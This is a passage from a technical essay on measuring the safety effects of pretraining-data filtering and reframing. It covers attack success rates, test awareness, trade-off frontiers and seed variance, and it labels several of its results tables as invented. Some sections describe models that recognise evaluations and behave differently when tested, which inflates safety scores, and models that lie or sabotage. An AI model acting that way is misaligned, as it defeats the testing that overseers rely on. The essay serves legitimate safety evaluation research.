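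A test of resistance to attackers can miss misalignment, because a model can become misaligned without any harmful fine-tuning, for instance if its reinforcement learning rewarded the wrong thing. Harmful fine-tuning can also cause misalignment, so a tester who runs adversarial fine-tuning should ask the model about unrelated subjects afterwards, which takes little extra work.

The other overlap is more serious. A misaligned model can use dangerous knowledge itself, so knowledge of weapons or intrusion counts against success in the case of misalignment too. A rough formula shows how the two concerns combine:

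$$\text{expected harm} = p \times d$$

where p is the chance that something directs the model towards harm and d is the damage it could then do. With public weights, other people largely determine p, so the developer has to reduce d. With misalignment, the model's dispositions determine p, and the developer can work on both.

Filtering information out of the pretraining data can lower d, the damage a model could do, but also raise p, the chance that it acts harmfully. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of acting harmfully and could do 100 units of damage, for an expected harm of 2. If filtering reduces the damage to 60 units and p stays the same, the expected harm falls to 1.2. But if the filtered model is also worse at recognising harm, and p rises to 4%, the expected harm is 2.4. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much p changes when a model loses this kind of knowledge.

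The second overlap therefore means that, in all four cases, the model should also lack the small body of information that could cause catastrophic damage. This doesn't produce a single criterion, because a model that knows nothing about weapons can still lie to its users or sabotage a program, and an agent with a search tool may look up what its developers removed.

### A model that recognises the test

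All these outcomes, except measurements of a model's internal activations, depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. If a reframed model is better than a filtered one at telling when it is being evaluated, an ability called test awareness, it could score as safer without being safer.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They used the difference as a direction for scoring other prompts. At each model's best layer, the scores separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7. In the Olmo models, the signal was present in the base model and grew stronger after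 instruction tuning, so testing before post-training doesn't avoid the problem.

Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary conversations, so the signal may partly reflect style. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open models in which test recognition largely followed the benchmark's format. A model that reacts to format could still give misleading scores, even if it doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

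Checking the model's output for remarks about being tested isn't reliable. When Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate such remarks from 0 to 3, it scored about 3–6% of outputs from the post-trained Olmo models above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored roughly 57–67% above zero. The judge had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt on the first scale, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap that large makes either count hard to trust.

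Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned the test, and another in which mentioning it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work improved safety scores, although the models never mentioned being tested. This third result is the most worrying for anyone who changes training data. OpenAI says the same may have happened in its own experiment with documents about AI. One of the documents it prints describes an AI monitor that checks another system's code in a secure data centre, which resembles a real safety test.

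Reframed web text rarely describes AI evaluations, so it is less likely to have this effect. It could still teach a model to adopt a critical voice whenever a prompt resembles a safety lesson, as blunt benchmark requests might. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accidental dependence on a test's features from strategic dependence, in which the model behaves differently to serve some other aim. The paper treats behaviour inside the test as insufficient to tell the two apart. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accidental dependence is far more likely, but either kind would inflate the score.

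The problem affects the four cases unequally. It can distort misuse scores. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signal of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. Searching for the best attack gives some protection, because the search can find wordings that don't look like a test. For accidental harm, the tester can use real conversations.

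Misalignment is the hardest case to test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't carry out in real use yet, so a model may recognize a test from the task alone. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because it too often mentioned that it was being tested.

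A reframing study could check for the problem by writing each harmful request in two styles, one like a benchmark and one like an ordinary message with a reason, some background and a few typos. Suppose the filtered model complies with 30% of the benchmark-style requests and the reframed model with 12%, but the rates for the ordinary messages are 34% and 27%. The advantage of reframing would shrink from 18 points to 7, and the smaller figure would better estimate how much reframing helps in real use.

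Researchers with access to the weights can also run a more direct check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Applying the same adjustment to the filtered and reframed models would show whether the difference between them depends on recognising the test.

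### Two verdicts on one set of results

These invented results are for three models that differ only in their pretraining data. The two safeguard rows give the success rate of the best prompts against a hosted version with the company's classifiers on.

| Outcome | Raw data | Filtered | Reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text from neutral prompts | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Veiled threats and scams recognised | 84% | 70% | 86% |
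| Harmful answers after benign fine-tuning | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Weapons-related biology questions answered correctly after adversarial fine-tuning (guessing: 25%) | 52% | 31% | 49% |
| Propaganda leaflets written after adversarial fine-tuning | 95% | 92% | 80% |
| Accurate weapons information obtained despite safeguards | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Propaganda leaflets obtained despite safeguards | 15% | 11% | 4% |

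A developer who plans to release the weights should choose the filtered model, although the reframed model is better on five of the seven rows. After adversarial fine-tuning, the filtered model is 6 points above guessing on weapons-related biology, and the reframed model is 24 points above. The reframed model's lower rate of propaganda after the same kind of attack doesn't make up for this, because a rate of 80% would hardly hinder anyone. However, the filtered model is worse at recognizing threats and scams, so it would be a worse starting point for people who want to build moderation tools.

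A company that offers a hosted assistant should choose the reframed model. The company's safeguards keep accurate weapons information almost equally rare with either model, but the reframed model writes propaganda about a third as often and recognises many more threats and scams. The two models score almost the same on neutral prompts, so comparing their default output wouldn't have shown which to choose. If customers can fine-tune the assistant, the reframed model has another advantage, because reframing lowers the rate of harmful answers after benign fine-tuning from 30% to 17%.

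The second verdict depends on the company keeping control of the weights. If someone stole them, the safeguards would be gone and the filtered model would have been the better choice. A company worried about theft could delete the weapons biology and reframe everything else, though it would have to train and test that model separately. If the assistant will also carry out long tasks on its own, the company needs another test before it can judge misalignment, because the table only covers answers to prompts.

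## Reporting a trade-off frontier instead of a single score

Both verdicts depended on all seven rows of results. If the testers had averaged the rows into one safety score, the developer releasing the weights and the company hosting an assistant would have received the same ranking, and it would have been wrong for one of them. A trade-off frontier keeps the outcomes separate and discards a model only if some alternative is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one.

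### Dominance

Suppose testers measure four outcomes and express each so that lower is better: the rate of harmful text in default output (h), the error rate on knowledge questions (k), the attack success rate of the best attack within effort b (a_b), and the attack success rate after t tokens of later training (r_t). The results for model m are

$$L(m) = (h,\; k,\; a_b,\; r_t)$$

Model A dominates model B if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one:

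$$L_i(A) \le L_i(B) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad L_j(A) < L_j(B) \text{ for some } j$$

The frontier consists of the tested models that no other tested model dominates. It depends on which models the researchers tried, so testing a new model can remove an old one from the frontier. It also depends on their choice of b and t.

Definitions of the frontier vary. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which compares chatbots by users' preferences on several kinds of task, excludes a model only if another is strictly better on every objective. Under that rule, a model that ties with a rival on one outcome can stay on the frontier even if it does worse on all the others.

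### How weights pick the winner

A weighted sum can rank either of two models first if neither dominates the other. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Attack success rate | Error rate on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 20% | 40% |
| Reframed | 30% | 20% |

The combined score gives attacks a weight of w and knowledge a weight of 1 − w, and lower is better. With w = 0.5, the reframed model wins, scoring 25 to the filtered model's 30. With w = 0.8, the filtered model wins, 24 to 28. The ranking reverses at w = 2/3. More accurate measurements wouldn't settle which model is better, because that depends on the choice of weight.

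The weights in a combined score can also go unnoticed. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) averages a safety score, an over-refusal score and a capability score into one overall figure. The safety score covers eight benchmarks and the over-refusal score two, so each over-refusal benchmark counts four times as much as each safety benchmark.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that the mix of test questions also acts as a weight. A cautious model might refuse 20% of harmless requests and answer 5% of harmful ones, while a permissive model refuses 5% of harmless requests and answers 20% of harmful ones. If 90% of a benchmark's requests are harmless, the cautious model makes errors on 18.5% of all requests and the permissive model on 6.5%. If 90% are harmful, the two error rates swap.

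### Five pretraining objectives on two axes

An early frontier for pretraining methods came from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The aim was to reduce toxic text, personal information such as email addresses, or Python code that breaks PEP8, the language's style guide. For each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and five training objectives used the ratings in different ways:

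| Objective | What it does with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with poor average ratings and repeats the rest |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, then generates text after the "good" marker |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the tokens in badly rated passages less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives better-rated passages more weight |
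| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives more weight to passages that rate better than the model predicted |

Conditional training intervenes on stance by labelling the training data. Maini and colleagues describe their harmfulness tags as an extension of earlier work with such labels.

For the first axis, each model wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt. The scorer from training rated them, and the average was the misalignment score. The second axis was a stand-in for capability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model:

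$$D \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{p_{\text{model}}(x_n)}$$

where the x_n are 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 (or by Codex, a related model, for the programming task). D is low if the small model finds these texts almost as probable as GPT-3 does. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. A more serious weakness is that the scorer that guided the training also judged the result, so a model could do well by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

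On toxicity, conditional training lowered the misalignment score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and did best of the five objectives on both misalignment and capability. On personal information and code style, it was on the frontier but didn't beat every alternative on both measures. Filtering had a lower misalignment score on code style but the largest capability penalty on both tasks. The chart's caption describes conditional training as strictly optimal on code style, but filtering's lower misalignment score contradicts this.

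Korbak and colleagues name two exceptions to the success of conditional training, both involving outcomes that weren't on the chart. Filtering did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Unlikelihood training was more robust on toxicity when another language model wrote prompts to provoke the model over ten rounds, using the most successful prompts so far as examples. But it did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, a test on which conditional training slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining. With robustness as a third axis, unlikelihood training would join the frontier for toxicity despite its poor results elsewhere, whereas a researcher who saw only the two-axis chart would have dropped it.

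Harmful output kept rising over the ten rounds for all five objectives, with no clear plateau, so a_b needs its effort stated.

### Comparing curves instead of points

The main chart by Korbak and colleagues shows one chosen setting per objective. Most methods have a setting that trades one outcome for another, such as how much text a filter removes. If two methods are compared at arbitrary settings, each may do better on one outcome, even if one method offers a better trade-off at every level. Rathi and Radford avoided this by varying how much their filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For any given loss on medical text, which they wanted the model to predict badly, removing individual tokens led to a lower loss on biology than removing whole documents. A reframing study could do the same by varying the harmfulness score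 at which rewriting starts.

Compute can also be an outcome. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that confines what a model learns from biology articles to one part of the network and then deletes that part. The researchers plotted the loss on biology against the loss on other subjects at regular intervals during training and marked the points of equal compute. The method had a better trade-off than either a weak or a strict filter, but it slowed general learning by 6%. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for the strict filter, so a developer who cared only about resistance to retraining would have no reason to prefer the method to that filter. For reframing, the compute needed to generate the rewritten text belongs in the comparison.

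### A frontier from the forum-post experiment

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to clean web text and reported prediction loss and scores on two toxicity tests for 14 combinations of training data and detoxification method. Lower is better on all three measures. Readers can find the frontier for either toxicity test by sorting the models from lowest to highest loss, breaking ties by lower toxicity, and keeping only the models with lower toxicity than every model above them.

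| Training data and method | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | On the frontier for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.60 | 41.40 | 31.15 | Both |
| 10% posts, prompting | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | Both |
| Clean, prompting | 2.62 | 32.12 | 31.00 | Neither |
| 10% posts | 2.62 | 49.50 | 46.08 | Neither |
| Clean, weak steering | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 | RealToxicityPrompts |
| 10% posts, weak steering | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 | Both |
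| Clean, supervised fine-tuning | 2.68 | 39.27 | 28.00 | Neither |
| Numerical toxicity labels | 2.71 | 22.02 | 28.32 | Neither |
| Clean, preference training | 2.71 | 38.86 | 29.67 | Neither |
| Clean, medium steering | 2.72 | 28.31 | 20.41 | Neither |
| Sentence labels | 2.73 | 18.99 | 30.09 | Neither |
| 10% posts, medium steering | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 | Both |
| Clean, strong steering | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 | RealToxicityPrompts |
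| 10% posts, strong steering | 3.23 | 2.63 | 7.11 | Both |

Prompting here means instructing the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. A rise of 0.01 in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Strong steering of the 10% model raises the loss by 0.63 compared with the clean model, which nearly halves that probability.

On ToxiGen, the clean model stays on the frontier only because it has the lowest loss, and every other frontier model was trained on forum posts. Whether the clean model with prompting is on the frontier depends on the definition. It has the same loss as the 10% model with prompting but higher toxicity, so the 10% model with prompting dominates it. Under the rule in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, the clean model with prompting would stay on the frontier.

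On RealToxicityPrompts, the frontier also includes two steered clean models, so three of its seven models were trained on clean data. RealToxicityPrompts is probably the fairer test, because Li and colleagues chose the 10% share after seeing that steering worked best at that share on ToxiGen.

A separate comparison in the same paper changes the RealToxicityPrompts frontier again. After preference training, the 10% model had a toxicity of 13.02 and a loss of 2.73, so it dominates both the 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering. A model with 5% posts and preference training also joins the frontier, with a toxicity of 19.85 and a loss of 2.70. The ToxiGen frontier doesn't change.

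### Differences too small to trust

The clean model with weak steering is on the RealToxicityPrompts frontier because its toxicity is 24.83 instead of 24.84. That difference is too small to justify choosing a model, especially since Li and colleagues' table doesn't show how much their two runs of each data mixture varied.

The best evidence on how large such variation can be comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three one-billion-parameter models on each of 25 pretraining data sets, changing only the random seed between the three. They then put each model through the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, producing 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The data set explained 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run 32%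 and the post-training seed 19%. Comparing two data sets using one model from each reversed the order found using all the models in 23.4% of cases.

When a single model's rate was used to estimate the rate for its data set, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two data sets is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points, so the difference would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be convincing. With three pretraining runs per data set, the standard error for each data set's rate falls to 1.99 points, and the required difference falls to about 5.5 points.

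If the same error applied to Maini and colleagues' attack success rates, the 5.2-point advantage of rewriting over raw data could easily be due to chance, and the 10.2-point advantage over filtering would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two groups used different prompts, judges and later training.

The best attack also varies between runs. When two models were pretrained separately on the same data, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, worked best on both in only 27% of comparisons. Testers therefore have to repeat the search for attacks on each run instead of reusing the prompt that worked best on another.

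Other outcomes need their own margins. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a 3-billion-parameter model ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds. But the measured effect of an extra training stage on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so its direction was uncertain. Benign fine-tuning adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a small Llama model on the same harmless instructions with five seeds and, in the most extreme case, got harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

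Sampling also adds noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends sampling at least ten answers per prompt for deployment decisions.

Researchers can build these margins into the frontier by removing a model only if another is better by more than the margin on one outcome and not worse by more than the margin on any other. Suppose repeated runs had shown that differences of up to 1 point of toxicity or 0.01 in loss were unreliable. In the 14-model table, the clean model with strong steering would leave the RealToxicityPrompts frontier. Compared with the 10% model with medium steering, its loss is higher by more than the margin, and its 0.95-point toxicity advantage would no longer count. The clean model with weak steering and the 10% model with prompting would be tied.

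### Rules for choosing one model

A frontier narrows the choice, but a developer still has to pick one model. On the ToxiGen results, sensible-looking rules lead to five different choices:

| Rule | Chosen model |
|---|---|
| Count 0.01 in loss as 1 point of toxicity and take the lowest total | 10% posts, weak steering |
| Allow a loss of at most 2.62, then take the lowest toxicity | 10% posts, prompting |
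| Allow a toxicity of at most 10, then take the lowest loss | 10% posts, medium steering |
| Take the lowest toxicity | 10% posts, strong steering |
| Take the lowest loss | Clean |

A weighted score suits a developer who would accept the trade-off it implies. It is dangerous where no gain elsewhere could make up for a failure, such as giving usable weapons instructions. It can also miss part of the frontier. On RealToxicityPrompts, no set of weights gives the clean model with weak steering the best score, because either the 10% model with prompting or the 10% model with weak steering always scores higher.

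Minimum thresholds prevent a good result on one outcome from cancelling a bad one on another. *Deep Ignorance* set a goal of this kind, that the filtered models should know significantly less about biological threats than the unfiltered model while keeping comparable general knowledge. Researchers should define "comparable" numerically before the experiment starts. Thresholds can also make tiny differences decisive. In the ToxiGen example, lowering the maximum loss from 2.65 to 2.64 would change the choice from a model with a toxicity of 16.25 to one with 29.07, so researchers should report the results on either side of the limit.

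Naming a primary outcome in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A default measure, such as Maini and colleagues' attack success rate after benign fine-tuning, protects against this only if the researchers committed to it before seeing the results. Before each experiment, Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions and how they would interpret the results, and they labelled later findings as exploratory.

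Judging by a primary outcome alone leads to extreme choices, such as the strongly steered model, whose predictions were badly damaged. The most defensible rule for a stance intervention is therefore to choose a primary outcome and set limits on the others, all in advance and based on the threat.

### The case for a single score

A single score is useful in practice because it is easy to understand, allows comparison across many studies, and helps a company choose which model to release. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) shows that a frontier may do little to narrow the choice. On one benchmark suite, 7 of 8 models were on the frontier. On another, the frontier contained between 11 and all 21 of the models, depending on how the researchers combined the lower-level scores. Many of these models would be the best choice only for someone with very unusual preferences,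 so the paper proposes scores based on a sample of possible preferences.

The problem gets worse as researchers add outcomes, since each is another way for a model to avoid being dominated. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence of success. For example, a model that produces only blank lines never writes anything harmful, so it would be on the frontier unless another model also had a harmful-output rate of zero.

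But a score can't replace the separate results. Readers need those results to calculate a score with their own weights, and they can't recover them from the score alone. *Adversarial Pragmatics* allows a decision maker to combine the outcomes for a particular deployment, but treats the combination as a new claim that needs its own justification.

Researchers who publish a single score should also report how much its weights can change before a different option scores best. On ToxiGen, the 10% model with weak steering scores best if a 0.01 rise in loss counts as much as 0.4 to 4.3 points of toxicity. The 10% model with prompting scores best only between 4.3 and 6.2 points, so the choice of weak steering is much less sensitive to the weights.

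### A specimen report

Suppose a company plans to host an assistant that customers can fine-tune, and its main concern is accidental harm to ordinary users. Before training, it decides to judge the intervention by how often the model answers ordinary requests harmfully after benign fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. It also requires at least 75% accuracy on questions about harmful subjects and allows the model to refuse at most 5% of harmless requests about those subjects.

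The report would list the judge, the decoding method and the compute used for rewriting. It could also include Maini and colleagues' "data safety report card", which shows the distribution of harmfulness scores in a data set and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories occur. The card describes the training data, so it can't replace tests of the model's behavior.

These are invented results, averaged over three pretraining runs per row. The figures after ± are standard errors across those runs. Each ingredient is added to the filtered data on its own, and the last row combines the reframed text, refusal dialogues and moral education.

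| Training data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Knowledge | Harmless requests refused | Success of best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.0 ± 0.5% | 80% | 3% | 60% |
| Filtered | 5.0 ± 0.5% | 62% | 3% | 55% |
| Filtered and reframed text | 2.5 ± 0.4% | 77% | 4% | 45% |
| Filtered and politely reworded text | 4.0 ± 0.5% | 77% | 3% | 54% |
| Filtered and refusal dialogues | 3.0 ± 0.4% | 63% | 9% | 40% |
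| Filtered and moral education | 4.0 ± 0.5% | 66% | 4% | 50% |
| All three ingredients | 1.5 ± 0.3% | 78% | 8% | 30% |

Four models are on the frontier: the raw-data model, the model with politely reworded text, the model with reframed text and the full combination. The combination gives the fewest harmful answers but refuses too many harmless requests, so the company should choose the model with reframed text alone. Its rate of harmful answers is also 1.5 points lower than that of the model with polite rewording, with a standard error of about 0.64. This is fairly good evidence that the criticism contributes something beyond cleaner wording.

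Testing ingredients separately can miss how they work together. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression made their 113-million-parameter models harder to retrain even on unfiltered data, but that its trade-off with general performance was much better when they also filtered out medical documents. In the specimen, the obvious next model to train is the full combination without refusal dialogues, because those dialogues probably cause most of the over-refusal.

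The seven rows require 21 pretraining runs. A group that can't do that many could train the raw, filtered and reframed models three times each and the other four once, for 13 runs in total, but it should treat small differences between ingredients as tentative.

The report would also show how the three main models respond to more effort and more training:

| Model | Best attack after 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
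|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 35% | 50% | 60% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Filtered | 25% | 43% | 55% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Reframed | 12% | 30% | 45% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

The reframed model's advantage over the filtered one grows to 2.5 points after 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, then shrinks to 1 point after 100 million. The company's choice is sound for customers who fine-tune on up to about 10 million tokens. For a customer who fine-tunes on 100 million, the company should test the fine-tuned model again before release.
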